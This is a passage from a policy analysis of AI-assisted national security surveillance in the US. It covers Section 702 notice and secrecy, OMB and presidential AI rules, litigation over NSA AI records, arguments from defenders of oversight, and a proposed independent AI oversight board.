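A fair assessment would therefore compare AI with the people who do the work now, but Toomey doesn't make that comparison or give figures on how often human analysts are wrong. His argument is stronger if it is about scale. A careless analyst affects only their own cases, while a flawed model can make the same mistake in every case it handles, and its mistakes may spread further as agencies share their tools. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the intelligence agencies and the military 120 days to start exchanging AI models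 and data for tasks they have in common. If two agencies then use the same model and reach the same conclusion about someone, their agreement may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

### Testing AI before agencies use it

In his Senate statement, Toomey proposed holding national security agencies to the same basic rules as the rest of the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, had published draft rules in November 2023 for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies would have to assess a system's likely effects before using it, reduce the risks and list the system in a public inventory. The draft covered surveillance-related risk assessments, face matching, location monitoring and immigration decisions. These categories include nearly everything in Toomey's evidence.

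But the draft exempted intelligence agencies and "national security systems", a legal category of government computer systems that many federal AI rules leave out. Toomey called this a "two-tiered approach". He wanted exceptions only for specific uses, with a public explanation of why national security required each one. He argued that Congress should press the president to make the change and pass a law if that failed. In his 2021 article, he had also praised proposals for mandatory civil rights assessments, independent testing and a way for people to get mistakes corrected.

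Testing would address the problem in the invented example fairly directly. Before using a system, an agency could run it on people it had already investigated and cleared, count how many it flagged, and compare the results for different groups. Measuring how many real threats the system catches would be harder, because there are few confirmed cases to test it on. The rules also wouldn't apply to the local police who made the wrongful arrests, because OMB doesn't oversee them.

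OMB issued its final rules in March 2024. The ACLU welcomed the wide range of uses they covered but complained that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the rules. That October, President Biden signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security, along with a framework that gave Toomey part of what he had asked for. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework banned some uses and required agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high impact" ones. An agency could seek a yearly waiver if the practices would, for example, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

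One commentator in Just Security found it encouraging that the government had banned any uses at all, and thought the framework matched the OMB rules closely. But the ACLU objected that the framework contained "few substantive safeguards" for many activities and largely let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks. The privacy group EPIC likewise noted in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* that most of the oversight appeared to be inside the agencies. These are serious weaknesses, since an agency that tests its own system in secret has little reason to look hard for faults.

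Even this framework lasted less than two years before Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised the new memorandum for not replacing the old one's banned uses, high-impact category and minimum practices.

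The new memorandum forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little if, as Toomey argues, the law already permits too much. The memorandum also requires testing, mainly to ensure systems are secure and work as intended. A system could pass such a test and still make three times as many mistakes about one group as about another, because the memorandum doesn't require agencies to compare error rates across groups.

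It also ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy is supposed to match the current OMB rules for civilian agencies as far as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". If officials follow those rules closely, Toomey could still get much of what he asked for in 2023. The government doesn't appear to have published the policy yet.

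## Why courts and Congress have trouble checking AI surveillance

Nobody outside an agency can judge whether it tests its AI properly without knowing that it uses AI. Toomey's third argument is that secrecy already keeps basic facts about surveillance from courts and Congress, and AI gives the agencies more to hide. Most of his evidence comes from litigation over Section 702 and predates today's AI systems.

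### Defendants who never find out

A criminal trial should be a good place to test whether surveillance is legal, because the defendant has a lawyer and a strong reason to object. Prosecutors must notify a defendant when they use evidence "obtained or derived from" Section 702 surveillance of that person. *Concealing Surveillance*, a September 2023 Just Security article by Toomey and Sarah Taitz, reports that the Justice Department gave no such notices from 2008 to 2013. The department then notified eleven defendants by 2018 and, as far as Taitz and Toomey could tell from public court dockets, none in the next five years.

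They suspect that the department secretly adopted a very narrow reading of "derived from". The department might, for example, count evidence as derived from the surveillance only if agents cited the surveillance when they applied for a warrant. It sent prosecutors a 32-page memo on the phrase in 2016 but refused to publish it.

Agents can also hide where a lead came from through "parallel construction", obtaining the same information again from another source. Suppose an intercepted email reveals that a man will land in Miami with a bag of cash. Agents could ask customs officers to pick him for a search that looks random, and the court file would begin with the search. If he suspects surveillance and asks about it, prosecutors can argue that their evidence wasn't derived from it in a classified filing that his lawyer can't read or answer.

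Taitz and Toomey can't prove that this explains the missing notices, and Section 702 surely contributed nothing to some prosecutions in those years. But PCLOB reported in 2014 that the programme had contributed to "well over 100" terrorism arrests, and eleven is a small number by comparison. Officials might object that notices would alert foreign targets. Taitz and Toomey reply that a notice is one paragraph of standard wording that identifies neither the target nor the messages.

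### Plaintiffs who can't prove it

People the government hasn't charged can sue, but they must show that the surveillance affects them personally, a requirement known as standing. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations lacked standing to challenge Section 702 because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their messages.

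During the argument in that case, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the justices that criminal defendants would receive notice of the surveillance. He didn't know that the Justice Department's policy was to give none. According to Just Security's *Why Aren’t Criminal Defendants Getting Notice of Section 702 Surveillance — Again?*, Verrilli later asked senior government lawyers at a meeting whether anyone thought the policy was lawful, and nobody raised a hand. The first notices followed in October 2013.

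*Wikimedia v. NSA* got further. The foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged the NSA's scanning of internet traffic entering and leaving the US, and an appeals court let its claim proceed in 2017. The same court ended the case in 2021. Wikimedia had gathered enough public evidence to contest whether it had standing to sue, but the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The court agreed that the case couldn't continue without that evidence.

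The ACLU was counsel in both cases, according to the 2026 filing by the ACLU and CDT. Toomey is listed among the lawyers on that filing, but it doesn't identify who handled the earlier cases. After the two rulings, almost no one except criminal defendants can challenge the programme in open court, and defendants can do so only if prosecutors tell them about it. Xiaoxing Xi could at least point to emails that prosecutors had used against him.

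### When a model produces the lead

Taitz and Toomey don't discuss AI in their article, but AI would worsen the problem. Suppose an NSA model analyzes the Section 702 archive and flags a Detroit shopkeeper as a likely courier for a terrorist group. The NSA tips off the FBI, whose agents watch the shop, obtain bank records and use those records to get a search warrant. The judge who signs the warrant sees ordinary financial evidence. The shopkeeper doesn't know that the government read his messages or that software selected them.

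His lawyer would want to know which data the model used, how often it makes mistakes and whether an analyst checked its conclusion. If the tip was wrong, agents who already expected to find a courier may read too much into a weak pattern in the bank records. In an April 2024 Just Security article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Faiza Patel and Toomey warn that "black box" systems, whose training data and rules the public can't see, will make it even harder to contest such decisions in court.

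Taitz and Toomey want Congress to define "derived from" so that it applies whenever investigators relied on Section 702 surveillance of the defendant. The shopkeeper would then learn about the surveillance, but the one-paragraph notice wouldn't mention the model. The shopkeeper would learn about the model only if the NSA recorded its part in the tip and passed the record to prosecutors, and a court let the defence see it. Taitz and Toomey also ask Congress to make the Justice Department track how investigators use Section 702, and Congress could extend that duty to AI.

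### Secret readings of the law

Gorski and Toomey complain that the executive branch makes legal decisions in secret. The best-known example is the phone-records programme. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. For nearly a decade, the government interpreted this to cover the records of virtually every call to, from or within the US, on the theory that a small fraction might prove useful later. Americans learned about this interpretation only from Snowden's leaks.

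The ACLU and CDT expect agencies to make similar arguments about AI, claiming that they need a vast dataset because a model might find hidden patterns in it. This claim would be more plausible than it was for phone records, because a model can examine an entire dataset that is too large for analysts to read.

However, the FISA Court also approved the phone-records programme, and did so repeatedly. Elizabeth Goitein and Hannah James of the Brennan Center point out in Just Security's *Myths and Facts About Section 702 Backdoor Searches* that the three ordinary federal courts that later reviewed the programme all disagreed with the FISA Court. Two held it unlawful, though a higher court reversed one of those rulings on standing grounds, and the third doubted its legality. The programme is therefore better evidence against secret courts that usually hear only the government's side.

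StellarWind, the warrantless wiretapping program that began soon after September 11, is a closer example of what Gorski and Toomey criticize. Justice Department lawyers approved it in secret, and the public didn't see their reasoning until years later.

### What Congress knows

Members of Congress can read classified documents that courts never show to plaintiffs, but they can't easily use them in a public debate. In a Senate speech on 16 April 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *FISA* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden of the intelligence committee said that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. The Director of National Intelligence had refused to make the interpretation public, so Wyden wrote a classified explanation and urged his colleagues to read it in a secure room.

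Wyden also raised AI. He had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze information about Americans from bulk surveillance, and none denied it. This shows that the products could do such work, but not that an agency has used them for it. Wyden didn't connect the secret interpretation to AI, so the two may be unrelated.

Congress doesn't know how many Americans' messages the Section 702 archive contains, either. In *Review and Reform*, her testimony to the Senate, Goitein (2026) says the government has refused lawmakers' requests for even a rough estimate. The last public figure for collection, from 2011, was more than 250 million internet communications a year. The number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024, and Goitein thinks the yearly total is now probably closer to a billion. If collection had grown in proportion to targets,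 it would be about 820 million. Both numbers are guesses, and neither shows how many of the messages involve Americans.

ODNI reports that the Justice Department gave the relevant congressional committees a classified FISA Court opinion from September 2024 within 45 days. But the public, and most experts who might advise Congress, have to wait for a declassified version. The government had 180 days to review the court's 17 March 2026 opinion for release but missed the September deadline, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

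Citing WIRED, VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) reported that the court had objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, justifications or records that the law requires. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation for the delay by 6 November. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026), Jake Laperruque, a CDT lawyer who worked on the March brief with Toomey, accused the government of breaking the law. EPIC has since sued ODNI for the opinion. Congress is debating whether to renew the law while the public can't read the latest ruling on how agencies have followed it.

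### The lawsuit over the NSA's AI records

Toomey has also tried to get information about AI directly from the NSA. On 7 March 2024, the ACLU filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act with the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's inspector general. It asked for three groups of records:

- the October 2022 inspectors general report on the NSA's use of AI, and any responses to it;
- the NSA's AI roadmaps, plans, studies and inventories from January 2023 onwards, including a 60-day study of generative AI;
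- assessments since January 2022 of the risks to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.

The agencies had released nothing when the ACLU sued on 25 April. Toomey signed the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) as counsel, alongside Rather and two lawyers from the New York Civil Liberties Union. According to the complaint, the inspectors general had found basic gaps in how the NSA tracks its AI capabilities. If so, the NSA may not have had a full list of its AI systems, and Congress could hardly have obtained one.

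The outcome is unclear. The ACLU's case page (2024), last updated in May 2024, describes the suit as ongoing and lists no released records. In June 2025, *Parties* (Mealey's, 2025) reported on two lawsuits over AI records from the Defense Department and the NSA, in which the parties were still negotiating or the agencies had begun to hand over documents. One of these was probably the ACLU's. There is no public sign that the NSA has released the main studies.

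Civilian agencies have to publish much of this information in inventories of their AI systems, but intelligence agencies are exempt, as FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* noted. In April 2024, Patel and Toomey argued against such broad secrecy in Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that agencies must keep some operational details secret but wanted each agency to give ODNI or the Defense Department a detailed inventory of its national security AI. The inventory would cover each system's purpose, training data and risks, and reviewers would check whether the system belonged in the exempt category.

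Agencies would then have to publish the unclassified inventories and review the classified ones for release. Patel and Toomey also proposed annual reports with error rates and statistics on the people affected. But agencies can leave AI out of the documents they publish. For example, the FBI uses AI to score tips from the public, but its privacy assessment of that system doesn't mention AI.

Patel and Toomey cited the FISA Court opinions that the government already had to review for release to show that declassification can work. The example was reasonable in 2024, when such opinions had taught the public a great deal. But the overdue opinion of March 2026 shows that a legal duty to publish doesn't help much if officials miss the deadline and nobody makes them comply.

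### The case that oversight works

Defenders of Section 702 have a serious answer to much of this. Adam Klein, who directs a security and law centre at the University of Texas, told the Senate in January 2026 that nobody had documented a case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. Klein (2026) explains in *Review and Reform* that the 2024 reforms require the FISA Court to appoint an outside adviser for every annual review, and the Justice Department to audit every FBI US-person query within 180 days. The department's inspector general found that the FBI had adopted all the new query rules and that violations had fallen substantially.

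George Croner, a longtime opponent of a warrant requirement, adds in Just Security's *A Response to the Brennan Center’s “Myths and Facts”* (2026) that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. By his count, the FBI ran 2.9 million queries in 2021 and 5,518 in 2024. Most of that drop came before the 2024 law, as the count had already fallen to 119,383 in 2022. The FBI's own changes, made under pressure from the FISA Court and the Attorney General, probably did more to reduce the queries than Congress did.

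Klein's best argument for quick searches is that agents often need them before they have enough evidence for a warrant. He describes a query that connected someone in the US to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had already chosen targets and acquired the means to attack them, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks. He also notes that before the 2009 Fort Hood shooting, investigators failed to search a database that held the gunman's emails with a terrorist preacher. Both examples are good reasons to let agents search quickly in an emergency, but they don't settle whether agents need the same freedom the rest of the time.

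The 2024 law allowed congressional leaders, some committee leaders and their designated staff to attend FISA Court proceedings. Even Klein thinks that complicated executive branch procedures have made attending hard, and he wants Congress to remove those obstacles.

### Hasbajrami and the missing searches

The best court ruling for critics came in the case of Agron Hasbajrami. Police arrested him at a New York airport in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism without knowing that the government had used Section 702. Just Security recounts that he withdrew the plea after prosecutors told him. On his first appeal, the Second Circuit held that, under the Fourth Amendment, courts must judge a search of the archive for an American's messages separately from the original collection.

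The case then went back to a district judge. In an opinion made public in January 2025, she held that the FBI's searches for Hasbajrami's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she refused on other grounds to exclude the resulting evidence, and he stayed in prison. Toomey was counsel on the ACLU and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which the groups filed as friends of the court, so he didn't represent Hasbajrami. The Second Circuit heard the new appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

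Klein thinks the district judge was wrong. The judge relied on a Supreme Court decision that requires a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Klein argues that the Section 702 archive, unlike the phone, belongs to the government, and that an analyst could lawfully have read an email from the archive on the day it arrived. Croner calls the decision an outlier that the FISA Court has repeatedly rejected. Goitein and James reply that all four judges on ordinary appeals courts who have addressed the question rejected the FISA Court's approach, but concede that four district judges accepted the government's position.

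Hasbajrami could challenge the surveillance only because prosecutors told him about it. If they had kept silent, as they apparently did with every defendant from mid-2018 to 2023, there would have been no ruling.

Goitein and James also doubt the query statistics. In 2024, the Justice Department discovered that FBI agents had been using an "advanced filter function" to find Americans' messages without counting the searches or, probably, following the new rules for them. Croner replies that the FBI had fixed the problem by early 2025, so the 2025 total of 7,413 is largely reliable. But that reporting year began in December 2024, and some uncounted searches may fall within it. The 2024 total is even less reliable. The uncounted searches don't make a return to millions likely, but they mean the official figures are minimums.

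The filter matters to the debate about AI mainly because the FBI had held that using it didn't count as a query. Goitein and James worry that the bureau may have found other workarounds, "such as using artificial intelligence to analyze U.S. person communications", though they have no evidence that it has. But if officials decided that using an AI tool didn't count as a query either, its searches would be missing from the statistics that Klein and Croner rely on.

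Their defence also covers only Section 702. The FISA Court's annual review, the 2024 limits on queries and the statutory duty to notify defendants about Section 702 don't apply to collection under Executive Order 12333. Wyden supports a bill that would require a warrant to deliberately read an American's emails or texts, whether or not an agency collected them under FISA. The bill would cover more surveillance than a reform of Section 702 alone, but officials would still have to disclose enough for someone to enforce it.

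### An oversight board for AI

Patel and Toomey propose an independent authority to inspect all national security AI, either an expanded PCLOB or a new body like it. It would examine each system from planning to daily use, including its effects on civil rights. It would have access to classified documents, training data, test results and the models themselves. If a system's risks outweighed its value, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it. It would also have to seek declassification of its reports.

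Unlike people who sue, the inspectors wouldn't need to prove that an agency had spied on them. They could also examine programmes under Executive Order 12333. But the authority could only recommend changes, and Patel and Toomey acknowledge that such a board is no substitute for telling individuals about decisions that affect them and letting them seek a remedy.

PCLOB also had too few resources to serve as a model without changes. At the end of 2023, it had a yearly budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Four of its five members worked part-time, and vacancies often left it unable to operate. Patel and Toomey would give the AI authority full-time members, more technical staff and higher pay for specialists.

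They didn't address what happens if a president fires the members. In 2025, President Trump removed all three of PCLOB's Democratic appointees, leaving at most two people on the five-seat board. Two of the three sued, and a district judge ruled for them that May, but an appeals court soon put the ruling on hold. Congress could write protection against removal into the law for a new AI authority, but that would help little if the courts decide that the president may dismiss such officials at will. Part of the work would then be safer with people who answer to Congress, such as its own technical staff, if the agencies were required to let them see the systems.
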